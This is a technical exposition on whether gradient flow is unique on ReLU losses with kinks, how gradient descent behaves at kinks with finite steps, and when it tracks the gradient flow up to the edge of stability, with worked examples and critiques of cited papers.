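Kinks that bend upwards do not break uniqueness. *Identifiability, the KL property in metric spaces, and subgradient curves* (2022) credits Haïm Brézis's 1973 monograph with proving that a convex function has exactly one subgradient curve from each starting point. The result extends to weakly convex losses, for which L(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ‖² is convex for some constant ρ. *Characterizations of Lojasiewicz inequalities and applications* (2008) calls these functions semiconvex and states that each starting point has a unique absolutely continuous trajectory, defined for all time.

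The proof of uniqueness is short. Let θ and φ be two gradient flows with subgradients p and q. Weak convexity gives ⟨θ − φ, p − q⟩ ≥ −ρ‖θ − φ‖², so that

d/dt ‖θ − φ‖² = −2⟨θ − φ, p − q⟩ ≤ 2ρ‖θ − φ‖²

Grönwall's inequality turns this bound on the growth rate into a bound on the distance itself, which grows by at most a factor of e^(ρt) in time t. Paths that start at the same point have distance zero, so they stay together. The bound holds only forwards in time, so different paths can merge, for example when both reach the same convex kink and stop there.

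This theorem does not cover a loss with a concave ReLU kink, whatever the value of ρ. In the one-parameter loss with target 1, the slope drops from 0 to −1 at w = 0. Adding (ρ/2)w² changes the slope by ρw, which is zero there, so the drop remains. The theorem also does not cover the loss −(2/3)|x|^(3/2), because its second derivative tends to minus infinity at zero. Most training runs begin with some outputs too low and others too high, which produces concave kinks, so the theorem rarely covers the whole loss.

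### Ridges and refraction edges

However, concave kinks need not make paths branch. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021), Lyu, Li, Wang and Arora compare kinks to valleys, refraction edges and ridges. A path slides along the bottom of a valley and bends as it crosses a refraction edge. It can branch only after it reaches a ridge, where it can go down either side. Their example of a ridge is L(θ) = −|⟨θ, w⟩| for a fixed vector w, where a path at the origin can stay there for any length of time and then move along w or −w.

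If the flows on both sides of a ridge point away from it, a path from the interior of either cell cannot run into it. A path that only crosses kinks is therefore unique. Li, Zhou and Yan (2026), in *Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training*, study training under such conditions. They assume finitely many crossings, well separated in time, and a perpendicular speed on both sides of each kink that stays above some positive constant. They do not derive the separation of crossings from the training problem. They also use a classical formula, which implies that a crossing multiplies the perpendicular distance between two nearby paths by the ratio of outgoing to incoming perpendicular speed. If a path arrives at a concave kink with perpendicular speed 0.1 and leaves with 0.6, its perpendicular distance from a nearby path grows sixfold. The factor has no upper limit as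 the incoming speed tends to zero, so paths that barely cross can separate almost as if they had branched.

### Results for one hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer, averaging over a continuous range of inputs removes most of the kinks. Eberle, Jentzen, Riekert and Weiss prove a uniqueness theorem on this basis in *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows*. Its hypotheses are:

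- The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs with biases and a single output.
- The loss is the expected squared error over inputs in a cube, and the input distribution has a bounded density.
- The target is a continuous function of the input.
- At points where the expected loss has no gradient, the flow uses the limit of gradients for smoothed activations whose derivative at zero tends to 0.

Every starting point then has exactly one solution, defined for all time, in which degenerate neurons stay degenerate. This means that once a neuron's incoming weights and bias are all zero, they remain zero.

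Without this condition, uniqueness can fail, because averaging over inputs does not remove the kink at a degenerate neuron. Suppose that a single unit ReLU(w·x) without a bias learns the target x, with x uniform between 0 and 1. The expected loss, with the usual factor of one half, is (1/6)(ReLU(w) − 1)². This is the one-parameter loss up to a constant factor, so a path at w = 0 can again stay there for any length of time before it leaves. The theorem gets uniqueness by admitting only the path that stays at w = 0 forever.

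The averaging argument also does not extend to deeper networks. In the first layer, a unit has a pre-activation of exactly zero only on a hyperplane of inputs, which has probability zero. *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* points out that a deeper unit can have a pre-activation of zero on a set of inputs with positive probability. For example, a second-layer unit receives only its own bias on every input for which the whole first layer is off, so it switches on for all of them at once when the bias crosses zero.

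*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies two ReLU neurons that learn a target given by two weight vectors. It proves that for all initialisations outside a set of zero volume, the flow exists for all time, and the neurons' weight vectors stay nonzero and converge to the target vectors, in either order.

### An argument for almost every starting point

Jakhmola (2025), in *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures*, makes the far broader claim that the flow has a unique solution for almost all initialisations and input data. The claim covers compositions of polynomial layers with a piecewise polynomial activation that is zero at only finitely many inputs. One such activation is leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope α instead of setting them to zero.

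The proof follows the path from cell to cell. Inside the first cell the loss is a polynomial, so the Picard–Lindelöf theorem gives a unique solution until the path reaches the boundary. Jakhmola then solves the next cell's equation from the exit point, and repeats this at each boundary. But if the path slides, the flow in the next cell points back at the boundary, so no solution continues into that cell. This happens with leaky ReLU as well, in the previous section's example of a single unit with inputs 1 and −1, both with target −1. All starting weights near zero flow to w = 0 and stay there, which also contradicts the lemma's further claim that the flow is invertible outside a set of zero volume.

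Points where several kinks meet need a separate argument, since the path might be able to continue into more than one cell. Jakhmola considers a number of moments during training proportional to 1/r and, at each one, bounds the volume of starting points whose paths are then within about r of an intersection. The neighbourhood of an intersection of two surfaces has a volume of order r², so the total over all the moments is of order r, which tends to zero as r does. To turn a bound on the neighbourhood's volume into a bound on the volume of starting points, the proof assumes that running the flow backwards expands volumes by at most a constant factor. No such constant exists when there is sliding, because sliding compresses a region of positive volume onto a surface of zero volume.

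ReLU itself is zero on a half-line, and a corollary covers it by letting α tend to zero. The corollary states that the loss of a ReLU network with enough parameters decays exponentially from almost every starting point. The one-parameter example contradicts this, because its loss stays at 1/2 whenever w starts below 0.

### How theories of implicit bias cope

Many networks can fit the same data, and research on implicit bias studies which of them training will find. This requires following individual trajectories, so branching matters. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* calls a starting point non-branching if only one trajectory leaves it. Where there are several, the proofs use an arbitrary one.

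The main theorem concerns two-layer leaky ReLU networks trained on linearly separable data that is symmetric, meaning that whenever x is in the training set, so is −x, with the opposite label. With N hidden units and a small enough random initialisation, the flow converges in direction to the linear classifier with the widest margin, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(N−1)). The proof first shows that the units line up with the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels, or with its opposite. The network then behaves almost like one with two units, and the proof takes a limit in which the match is exact.

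Uniqueness matters at this limit because trajectories from nearby starting points approach some solution from the limiting point, and if there are several, it may not be the one the proof analysed. The theorem therefore assumes that a point is non-branching if its weights are small, each outgoing weight matches the length of the corresponding incoming weight vector, and the units form two groups, each pointing in a single direction close to the average or its opposite.

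The same paper shows that every starting point is non-branching if the data are orthogonally separable, that is, if inputs with the same label have positive inner products and inputs with different labels have zero or negative ones. Every training example then pushes a unit's pre-activation on a given input in the same direction, so each pre-activation moves one way throughout training and all the kinks are refraction edges. The leaky slope is essential because it keeps the pre-activation moving even when the unit is off, whereas with a plain ReLU the pre-activation can stop. The paper leaves general data to future research.

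A simpler approach is to set the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, do this "for convenience", following earlier work, in their analysis of deep ReLU networks. This does not make the trajectory unique if the equation only has to hold at almost every time. In the one-parameter example, the path that immediately leaves w = 0 violates the equation at only one instant, so it still counts as a solution. Fixing the derivative can also leave the equation with no solution, as the sliding example in the previous section showed.

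Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, restrict their theorem to networks with locally Lipschitz gradients, which excludes deep ReLU networks. They study networks whose output scales as the L-th power of the weights, with L greater than 2. They show that from a small enough start, the weights first either settle into a direction while remaining small or shrink towards zero. After they rescale weights and time, the training flow differs from a simpler reference flow only by a term proportional to δ^L, where δ is the size of the initial weights. If the gradients are locally Lipschitz, the two flows stay close for as long as the proof needs. For deep ReLU networks, the flows are differential inclusions, and Kumar and Haupt write that they cannot show that a smaller δ keeps the solutions close for long enough.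 They leave this problem open.

Park and colleagues prove guarantees for two-layer networks that hold for every solution. They also show that one can choose a solution for each dataset and initialisation in a measurable way, so probabilities and averages over random initialisations make sense even if some starting points have many trajectories.

### Branching from typical starting points

The examples of branching so far start exactly on a kink, which a random initialisation does with probability zero. That is not a general safeguard. A path can reach a convex kink, stop there, and still be there when the kink becomes concave. Take one hidden ReLU and an output bias,

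f(x) = ReLU(u·x) + b

and train u and b on two examples: input 1 with target 0, and input 0 with target −2. Start near u = 0.1 and b = 1. The output on the first example is too high, so u falls to zero while b is still positive. The loss is flat in u to the left of zero, so u stops exactly at the kink. The bias keeps falling, with db/dt = −(b + 1), because the second example pulls it towards −2.

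Once b is negative, the output on the first example is too low, and turning the unit on would reduce the loss. The allowed velocities for u at the kink now run from 0 to −b/2. The path can leave the kink at any moment, and it then tends to u = 2 and b = −2, where the loss is zero. It can also stay at u = 0 forever, in which case b tends to −1 and the loss to 1/2. Paths from every starting point close enough to the first one can also either leave or stay, so the set of starting points with more than one trajectory has positive volume.

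The trajectory in this example is still not unique if the network also trains a hidden bias and the outgoing weight, provided that the hidden bias starts negative, so that the unit is off on the second training example. Small changes to the data do not make the trajectory unique either. It is enough for a unit to switch off on the last training example for which it was on, and for the error on that example to change sign later. A first-layer unit in a deep network can stop in the same way.

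Leaky ReLU prevents this kind of stop, but in a deeper network a path can slide onto a ridge instead. Write φ for the leaky ReLU and let

f(x) = 2φ(φ(u·x) + s) − φ(φ(u·x))

with trained parameters u and s, inputs 1 and −1, and target −1 for both. Near u = 0, the loss changes with |u| at a rate proportional to (1 − α)² while s is positive, so paths slide along u = 0. Meanwhile s falls. When it passes zero, a second-layer unit switches off, and the rate becomes proportional to −(1 − α)². The path is now on a ridge and can leave on either side at any time. Again this happens for a set of starting points with positive volume, and it persists under small changes to the inputs. The network satisfies the assumptions of Jakhmola's lemma, so the lemma is false as stated.

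Branching from generic starting points therefore cannot be ruled out for deep networks trained on finite data without further assumptions about the network, the data or the initialisation. However, the example networks above are tiny and were built to show branching, and none of the works cited estimates how much of parameter space leads to a branch in a network of ordinary size.

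## What does gradient descent do at a kink when its steps are finite?

The next point in gradient descent always exists and is unique, because an update needs only the gradient at the current point, and software returns some vector there even on a kink. When the loss has a Lipschitz gradient, every sufficiently small step lowers it, but near some kinks a step of any fixed size can raise the loss.

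### The descent lemma

Suppose that the gradient of L has Lipschitz constant β, and write g for ∇L(θ). One update moves from θ to θ − ηg, and the fundamental theorem of calculus expresses the change in loss as an integral along the step:

L(θ − ηg) − L(θ) = −η ∫₀¹ ⟨∇L(θ − sηg), g⟩ ds

If the gradient stayed equal to g for the whole step, the right-hand side would be −η‖g‖². After a fraction s of the step, the point has moved a distance sη‖g‖, so the gradient has changed by at most βsη‖g‖. Integrating this error over s adds at most βη²‖g‖²/2, which gives the descent lemma:

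L(θ − ηg) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − βη/2)‖g‖²

The loss therefore falls at every step if η < 2/β, unless the gradient is zero. The proof works because the gain is proportional to η and the error to η², so a small enough step makes the error negligible compared with the gain.

At a kink the error is proportional to η as well. Suppose that a step crosses a kink after a fraction c of its length and that the gradient jumps by J there. For the rest of the step the gradient is about g + J, and the change in loss is

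−η‖g‖² − η(1 − c)⟨J, g⟩ + terms of order η²

Making η smaller doesn't help, because it shrinks the first two terms by the same factor. If the kink is convex, ⟨J, g⟩ is negative and the second term pushes the loss up. If the kink is concave, ⟨J, g⟩ is positive and the loss falls further than it would without the kink. The lemma's assumption fails at both types of kink, but its conclusion fails only at convex ones.

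This distinction limits what follows from a result in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (Katende, 2025). For a single neuron ReLU(wx + b) and one training example with nonzero input x and nonzero target y, Katende proves that the gradient of the squared loss has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps at the kink. But when y is positive, the kink is concave, and gradient descent still lowers the loss at every step if η < 2/(x² + 1).

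Katende proposes a substitute condition that bounds the generalised derivative of the update map θ ↦ θ − η∇L(θ) over a region containing the iterates. Katende acknowledges that this region must stay away from all kinks, because the update map jumps there. The condition can show that nearby runs stay close while they share an activation pattern, but it doesn't cover runs that cross a kink. Katende points out that the missing Lipschitz constant does not make training unstable.

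### Zigzagging along a kink

The simplest loss with a convex kink and somewhere to go along it is

L(x, y) = |x| + y

Its gradient is (1, 1) for x > 0 and (−1, 1) for x < 0. With step size 0.1 and a start at x = 0.03 and y = 0, gradient descent produces the following points:

| Step | x | y | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | −0.07 | −0.1 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.03 | −0.2 | −0.17 |
| 3 | −0.07 | −0.3 | −0.23 |

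Under gradient descent, x alternates between 0.03 and −0.07 forever, while y falls by 0.1 at every step. The gradient flow from the same start reaches the kink at x = 0 and slides along it, with y falling at speed 1, so both make the same progress in y.

In this example the loss happens to fall at every step, alternately by 0.06 and 0.14. With the loss |x| + y/2, which has a gentler slope in y, it rises by 0.015 on the first step and falls by 0.065 on the second. The average fall of 0.025 per step again equals the fall under gradient flow in a time of 0.1.

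Gradient descent need not take equal numbers of steps on the two sides of a kink. In the earlier example of a sliding path, with weights w₁ and w₂, the flow at w₂ = 3/4 moves towards the kink at speed 1/8 when the unit is off and 3/8 when it is on. With small steps, gradient descent therefore leaves the unit off for about three steps out of every four. The flow needs a ReLU derivative of λ = 1/4 to stay on this kink. Gradient descent uses only the derivatives 0 and 1, but they average about 1/4 over several steps.

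Chzhen and Schechtman (2026), in *On convergence rates of subgradient descent on semialgebraic functions*, prove a general version of this for constant step sizes and a class of losses that includes all piecewise polynomials. They project each iterate onto a nearby stratum and show that the projected points approximately follow ordinary gradient descent on the loss restricted to that stratum. In the example above, the stratum is the line x = 0, the restricted loss is y, and the match is exact. The error grows as the iterate gets farther from the stratum or closer to the stratum's edge, where lower-dimensional strata begin. The full loss can rise from one step to the next, so their proof tracks the restricted loss instead. The proof also has to handle runs that move between strata, at which point a different restricted loss starts to fall.

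The zigzag doesn't die out, because the gradient doesn't shrink near the kink. On the smooth loss x²/2, each update multiplies x by 1 − η, so the steps shrink as x approaches zero. On |x|, every step has length η, however close x is to zero. A constant step size therefore leaves an oscillation whose width is at most about the step size times the jump in the gradient. On |x|, the slope jumps by 2, so this limit is 2η, and the actual width is η. For a single ReLU kink, the limit is (η|δ|/m)‖∇z‖, where δ is again the loss derivative at the unit's output, z is the pre-activation and m is the number of examples. The oscillation is therefore narrow on a large dataset.

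If the step size shrinks towards zero, so does the oscillation. The steps must still add up to infinity, or the iterates may stop before they reach the kink. Steps proportional to 1/k meet both conditions. Lai and Song proved that iterates with such steps converge to a single point if they stay bounded, and Chzhen and Schechtman give a new proof.

### Crossing a kink at a whole step

When the flow crosses a kink without sliding, it can do so between two steps of gradient descent. Gradient descent changes its activation pattern only at a whole step, so it keeps using the old gradient until an iterate lands on the far side. This delay shifts its position by at most about the step size times the jump in the gradient. The shift is small, but it can determine which of two nearby runs ends with the lower loss.

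Li and colleagues show this with the loss

L(x) = (1/2)(x − 4)² + (1/2)(ReLU(x) + 3)²

The flow moves right at speed 4 − x when x is negative and at speed 1 − 2x when x is positive, so its speed drops from 4 to 1 at the kink. They take 204 steps of size 1/204 from two nearby starting points and score the final x by (1/2)(x − 1)², which plays the role of a validation loss. The update rule gives these results:

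| Starting x | First step with x > 0 | Final x | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6979 | 73 | 0.3678 | 0.1998 |
| −1.6950 | 72 | 0.3644 | 0.2020 |

The run that starts further from the target of 1 ends closer to it. After 72 steps it is still slightly left of zero, so it takes one more step at speed 4, when the other run has already slowed to speed 1. In that step it gains about 3/204 ≈ 0.0147 on the other run, five times the 0.0029 by which it started behind.

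Researchers sometimes differentiate a whole training run with respect to its starting point or settings, to choose better ones. Here the derivative of the score with respect to the start is −0.1216 for the run that begins halfway between the two points, and −0.0307 for the gradient flow. Both are negative, which favours the starting point on the right. But the actual difference in score, divided by the distance between the starts, is +0.7507, so the starting point on the left is better.

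### Why the derivatives do not converge

The reversal occurs because, under gradient descent, the final x is a sawtooth function of the starting x. Starting points whose trajectories cross zero at the same step form an interval about 5.7η wide, on which the final x increases with slope 0.193. At the boundary between two such intervals, the final x drops by about 0.82η. The average slope is therefore 0.193 − 0.82/5.7, or about 0.048, which is exactly the derivative of the flow.

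As η shrinks, the teeth get smaller and the final positions converge to those of the flow. But each tooth keeps its slope of 0.193, so the derivative of the run converges to a number four times too large. The missing factor of 1/4 is the ratio of outgoing to incoming speed at the kink. The mechanism was already known, and Li and colleagues prove the general result that gradient descent's distance from the flow is at most proportional to η, while the derivative of the run converges to a product of the derivatives inside the cells, without the factors for the crossings.

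The sawtooth also shows how often reversals should happen. The two starting points are 0.6η apart, so a boundary should lie between them for about 0.6/5.7 of all step sizes, or 10.5%. In the experiment, the order was reversed for 1,034 of 9,801 step sizes, also 10.5%. The best approximation therefore depends on how far apart the two runs start. The derivative of the run is right when they start so close together that both have the same activation patterns throughout. The derivative of the flow becomes accurate when the distance is small but still much larger than η, because the difference then averages over many teeth. When the distance is comparable to η, one has to work out the crossing steps.

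The main theorem gives a formula for them. If the flow crosses a kink at time t, gradient descent first lands on the far side at step

k = ⌈t/η − ⟨n, a⟩/u⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, n is the gradient of the pre-activation (with its sign chosen so that it points to the far side), and u is the rate at which the flow approaches the kink, measured along n. The vector ηa is the displacement of gradient descent from the flow when it arrives. It combines the difference in starting points, the error that builds up from taking finite steps inside the cells, and the effect of rounding at earlier kinks. In the scalar example the flow from the midpoint crosses after 72.1 steps, but gradient descent runs slightly ahead of it and needs 72. Without this correction, the formula would predict step 73 for both starts and miss the reversal.

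If the crossing steps are known, the theorem predicts the final parameters up to an error proportional to η². It assumes the separated crossings and positive crossing speeds described in the previous section, and starting points within a distance proportional to η of each other. Each number that the formula rounds up must be at least a fixed distance from every integer. The theorem doesn't cover sliding, simultaneous crossings or paths that touch a kink without crossing it.

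These conditions often fail even in very small networks. Li and colleagues trained networks with 4, 8 and 16 hidden units, 20 times each, on 64 examples. With 500 steps per run, 8, 11 and 19 runs respectively contained an update that changed several entries of the activation pattern at once. Smaller steps made such updates less common, but with 2,000 steps per run the widest network still had them in 12 runs. The rounding had little practical effect. When they used derivatives to choose among nine ways to weight the training data, they found the best one in 225 of 228 cases, compared with 227 when they predicted the crossing steps. So a reversal as large as the one in the scalar example is possible, but these experiments give no sign that it is common in networks.

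### Three objections to treating kinks as harmless

Siddharth Krishna Kumar (not Haupt's co-author) argues in *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) that kinks matter far more than the deep learning literature assumes. The paper makes claims about convergence, L1 penalties and stability at large step sizes. Much of its evidence is another form of the zigzag seen with a constant step size.

**Convergence.** Kumar trained a single ReLU unit with 500 weights on targets that are all negative, which makes the loss convex with its minimum at zero. Kumar cut the step size by a tenth whenever the loss rose. Over the last 1,000 updates, the recorded loss was constant, but the sum of the absolute weights kept jumping between two bands about 10⁻¹⁴ apart. The capture theorem applies to gradient descent on continuously differentiable functions. Kumar takes it to mean that, after some point, the distance to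 the minimum never grows, and sees the jumps as a violation of it.

However, the version in the paper's appendix guarantees only that iterates that get close enough to an isolated minimum stay close, which allows a tiny oscillation. The recorded loss was also about 4,462, and double-precision numbers of that size are about 9 × 10⁻¹³ apart. The true loss could have risen and fallen by less than this without triggering another cut in the step size. The run may therefore have been an ordinary constant-step zigzag, too small to show in the recorded loss.

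Kumar also notes that common schedules shrink the step size by a fixed factor at regular intervals, so the step sizes have a finite sum, whereas the convergence theorem of Davis and colleagues requires an infinite sum. This is correct, but the problem also arises on smooth losses. On x²/2, for example, step sizes of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on leave x at about 36% of its starting value. So Kumar's claim that gradient descent on differentiable losses still gets near the optimum under such schedules is false in general.

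The claim that kinks slow training down rests on worst-case bounds for convex functions. The bound on the number of steps needed to get within ε of the minimum is proportional to 1/ε if the gradient is Lipschitz, and to 1/ε² if only the function is. These bounds don't predict how fast a particular network will train. In Kumar's experiments with convolutional networks, GELU trained faster than ReLU, especially at greater depth, but the difference disappeared with batch normalisation, which standardises the inputs to each activation. A very sharp softplus was slower than ReLU despite being smooth, and Kumar has no explanation for this. All these runs used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, so they don't show what plain gradient descent does at a kink.

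**L1 penalties.** An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, to try to drive many weights to zero. Kumar proves that gradient descent on the penalty alone, with a constant step size η, ends up alternating between two values that are ηλ apart. A stronger penalty can therefore leave larger weights. With η = 0.01, two weights that start at 0.5053 end up alternating between 0.0053 and −0.0047 if λ = 1, and between 0.5053 and −0.4947 if λ = 100.

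This is the |x| example with slope λ, and the effect follows from the constant step size. The optimum is zero for every positive λ, although Kumar describes the outcome as a larger norm of the "optimal solutions". The effect doesn't depend on a kink either. With the smooth penalty (λ/2)w² and the same step size, λ = 300 doubles the weight's magnitude at every update.

The result does matter for networks trained with an L1 penalty. Kumar fine-tuned a large convolutional network with step size 0.003 and counted the weights smaller than 10⁻⁵ in absolute value. With SGD, 90% of the weights were below this threshold for λ = 0.002, but only 0.18% were for λ = 2. The width of the zigzag explains most of the difference. For λ = 0.002 it is 6 × 10⁻⁶, so a weight that has reached the kink stays below the threshold. For λ = 2 it is 0.006, and if the weights are spread evenly over that range, about 0.17%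 of them should be below the threshold at any moment. Kumar is right that plain gradient descent almost never produces exact zeros and that a stronger penalty needs a smaller step. But the kink is in the penalty, so a network with smooth activations would have the same problem.

**Stability.** On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. Neural networks often keep training beyond this limit, in the regime known as the edge of stability. Kumar argues that convex functions with bounded slopes behave in the same way, so the phenomenon isn't special to networks. The reason is a short calculation. If the slopes are at most G and θ* is a minimum, then convexity gives

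‖θ_(k+1) − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_k − θ*‖² − 2η(L(θ_k) − L(θ*)) + η²G²

The distance to θ* shrinks whenever the loss is more than ηG²/2 above its minimum, so the iterates must keep returning to that level, however large η is.

Kumar's argument assumes convexity and bounded slopes, but it doesn't need a kink. Its main example, the Huber loss, is quadratic near zero and linear further out, and has a Lipschitz gradient. The squared loss of a network with two trained layers violates both assumptions. Kumar also defines unstable convergence only as not diverging to infinity, whereas Cohen and colleagues reported that the sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays near it. On |x|, gradient descent can zigzag forever without any such rise, because the second derivative is zero wherever it exists.

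One of Kumar's criticisms concerns kinks directly. Ma, Wu and Ying (2022) estimated the curvature of ReLU networks near their minima from differences in the loss between nearby points. At a kink, this estimate depends on the spacing h between the points. For |x| at zero, it is (|h| + |−h|)/h² = 2/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks, although the curvature on either side is zero. A large estimate can therefore come from a kink rather than from strong curvature.

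## Does gradient descent follow the gradient flow in real networks?

In the smooth image classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained, gradient descent stays very close to the gradient flow until the curvature of the loss reaches a limit set by the step size. It does the same in some networks with kinks, but in others it leaves the computed flow from the start. Past the limit, gradient descent leaves the flow whether or not the network has kinks.

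### The stability threshold

The curvature that matters is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature along one direction, the matching eigenvector. On the quadratic loss (1/2)Sx², which has curvature S everywhere, the gradient is Sx and one step of gradient descent gives

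x_(k+1) = (1 − ηS)x_k

If S is positive and below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so x shrinks towards zero. If S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. On a quadratic with several variables, gradient descent acts separately along each eigenvector, so the sharpness determines whether it diverges. With curvatures of 20 and 1, the step size limit for stability is 0.1. A step size of 0.09 multiplies the steep coordinate by −0.8 at each step, and a step size of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2.

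Gradient flow has no step size and converges on this loss for every positive S, so gradient descent must stop following it once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Below that value, the two can still differ because gradient descent takes straight steps where the flow curves.

### How to measure the distance

Cohen and colleagues trained their eleven small networks on the first 5,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The fully connected networks used tanh, ReLU, ELU, softplus or hardtanh. The convolutional ones combined tanh, ReLU or ELU with either max-pooling or average pooling. They trained each network separately with the squared loss and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

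They first approximated the flow with the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which combines four gradients per step to follow a curve much more accurately than gradient descent. They set the step size to α divided by the latest measured sharpness, with α equal to 1 or 0.5. At α = 1, a step along the sharpest direction of a quadratic multiplies the coordinate by 0.375, close to the exact value e^(−1) ≈ 0.368. The method therefore remains stable where gradient descent with a fixed step size would not.

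They then ran gradient descent from the same initial weights at several step sizes η, chosen so that 2/η was evenly spaced between the initial sharpness and the highest sharpness on the Runge–Kutta path. They compared the weights of the flow at time t with those of gradient descent at the corresponding step, t/η. To save disk space, they multiplied each weight vector by a fixed random matrix with far fewer rows than there were weights, and stored only the result. If the matrix has k rows of independent standard normal numbers, the squared distance between two projected vectors is on average k times the true squared distance. A small distance between the projections is therefore good evidence that the weights are close.

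### Results by architecture

For every smooth network in this group, the distance was nearly zero until the sharpness reached 2/η and began to grow immediately afterwards. Discretisation error, the error from taking finite steps, was therefore small compared with the effect of instability. The results for networks with kinks were mixed, as were those from further experiments on other tasks:

| Network | Source of kinks | Before the sharpness reaches 2/η |
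|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with tanh, ELU or softplus | none | follows the flow |
| Convolutional, with tanh or ELU and average pooling | none | follows the flow |
| Fully connected, with ReLU and squared loss | ReLU | departs from the start |
| Convolutional, with tanh and max-pooling | max-pooling | follows the computed path |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-32 | mainly ReLU | follow the computed path |
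| Transformer | probably ReLU | departs from the start |
| Linear network with 20 layers | none | departs from the start |

For the hardtanh network, Cohen and colleagues refer readers to their description of the fully connected ReLU network. For the three other small convolutional networks with kinks, they refer readers to their description of the tanh network with max-pooling. If those descriptions also apply to these networks, gradient descent departed from the gradient flow in the fully connected networks with kinks but not in the convolutional ones. Cohen and colleagues give no reason for such a difference.

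The experiment used two standard image networks, ResNet and VGG (with and without batch normalisation), trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. With ten times as many images, the gradient jump at each kink tends to be smaller, which may help gradient descent follow the gradient flow. But that can't be the whole explanation, because gradient descent also followed the flow in the tanh network with max-pooling, which was trained on only 5,000 images.

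The Transformer learned to predict words in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The paper takes the network's architecture from an official PyTorch tutorial and does not name the activation. The tutorial uses PyTorch's standard encoder layer, which uses ReLU by default, so this network probably has kinks too.

### What a departure means

When the paths of gradient descent and Runge–Kutta differ from the start, Cohen and colleagues suggest that either the gradient flow does not exist, or Runge–Kutta found it but the steps of gradient descent were too large to follow it.

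The existence theorem for differential inclusions limits when the first reading can apply. It guarantees that a Clarke flow exists, but not that gradient descent converges as the step size goes to zero, which is how Cohen and colleagues define the flow. Any curve that the iterates approach in that limit is a Clarke flow, so if only one Clarke flow leaves the starting point, gradient descent must converge to it. Their flow can therefore fail to exist only if several Clarke flows leave the starting point.

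The linear network shows that gradient descent can depart from the gradient flow even when the loss is smooth. The network multiplies its input by 20 matrices in a row and has no activation function, so its squared loss is a polynomial in the weights. Its flow therefore exists and is unique, and gradient descent must approach it as the step size η shrinks. Gradient descent departed from the flow here because the steps were too large. Errors from individual steps can grow during training if nearby trajectories move apart, which happens where the loss has negative curvature.

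With kinks, a third possible explanation is that Runge–Kutta did not follow the flow accurately. On a smooth loss, its total error is proportional to the fourth power of its step size. When a step crosses a kink, part of it uses the gradient from the wrong side, and the resulting error shrinks only in proportion to the step size, as in gradient descent. The Runge–Kutta steps were also not always shorter than those of gradient descent. With α = 1, they are longer whenever the sharpness is below 1/η, half the threshold. However, errors in Runge–Kutta would not explain why the gradient descent runs with different step sizes also differed from one another.

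Repeating the experiment with much smaller steps for both methods would help explain the distance between them. If the distance shrank in proportion to the step size, the original steps were probably too large; otherwise, the new steps might still be too large, or the flow might branch. The reported runs are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because none used a step size below 2 divided by the highest sharpness on the Runge–Kutta path.

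Cohen and colleagues infer from the close agreement that the flow apparently exists, but the agreement does not show that the flow is unique. In the earlier example of a hidden unit that stops at a kink and may later restart, gradient descent steps slightly past the kink, where the unit is off and its weight has zero gradient. It then stays there at every small step size, so all the runs would agree on one of infinitely many solutions.

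### How long the agreement lasts

Even when gradient descent follows the gradient flow at first, it usually departs from it well before training ends. While training is stable, the sharpness tends to rise, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. For VGG with batch normalisation, it rose from 6.4 to a peak of 2,227.6 along the Runge–Kutta path. Gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 to stay stable throughout, and training would then take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the network reached 99% training accuracy in 329 steps. The stability threshold at that step size is a sharpness of 12.5, about twice the initial value, so gradient descent can follow the flow for only a small part of the rise.

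Sharpness rose too quickly in the other two standard networks for Runge–Kutta to finish. In VGG without batch normalisation, it had risen from 0.64 to 2,461.8 by the time training accuracy reached 37.1%. In ResNet, it had risen from 1.07 to 760.6 by the time accuracy reached 43.2%.

The sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Cohen and colleagues trained a tanh network with one hidden layer to fit polynomials of degree 3, 4 and 5, and the sharpness grew by factors of 1.2, 3.2 and 63.5 respectively. For the polynomial of degree 3, gradient descent could follow the flow to the end of training at a reasonable step size.

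### At the edge of stability

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. On the networks, it kept reducing the loss over long periods, though not at every step, while the sharpness stayed at or slightly above 2/η. This regime is called the edge of stability. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and levelled off near 300, the new value of 2/η, so the larger steps had been holding it down.

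A calculation by Damian, Nichani and Lee explains how. Suppose that the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction u around a centre θ, so that at some moment they are at θ + xu. If S is the sharpness at the centre, the gradient there is approximately

∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + xSu + (x²/2)∇S(θ)

The middle term changes sign with x and sustains the oscillation. The last term has the same sign whether x is positive or negative, so each step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. This effect grows with the square of the oscillation's size. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again.

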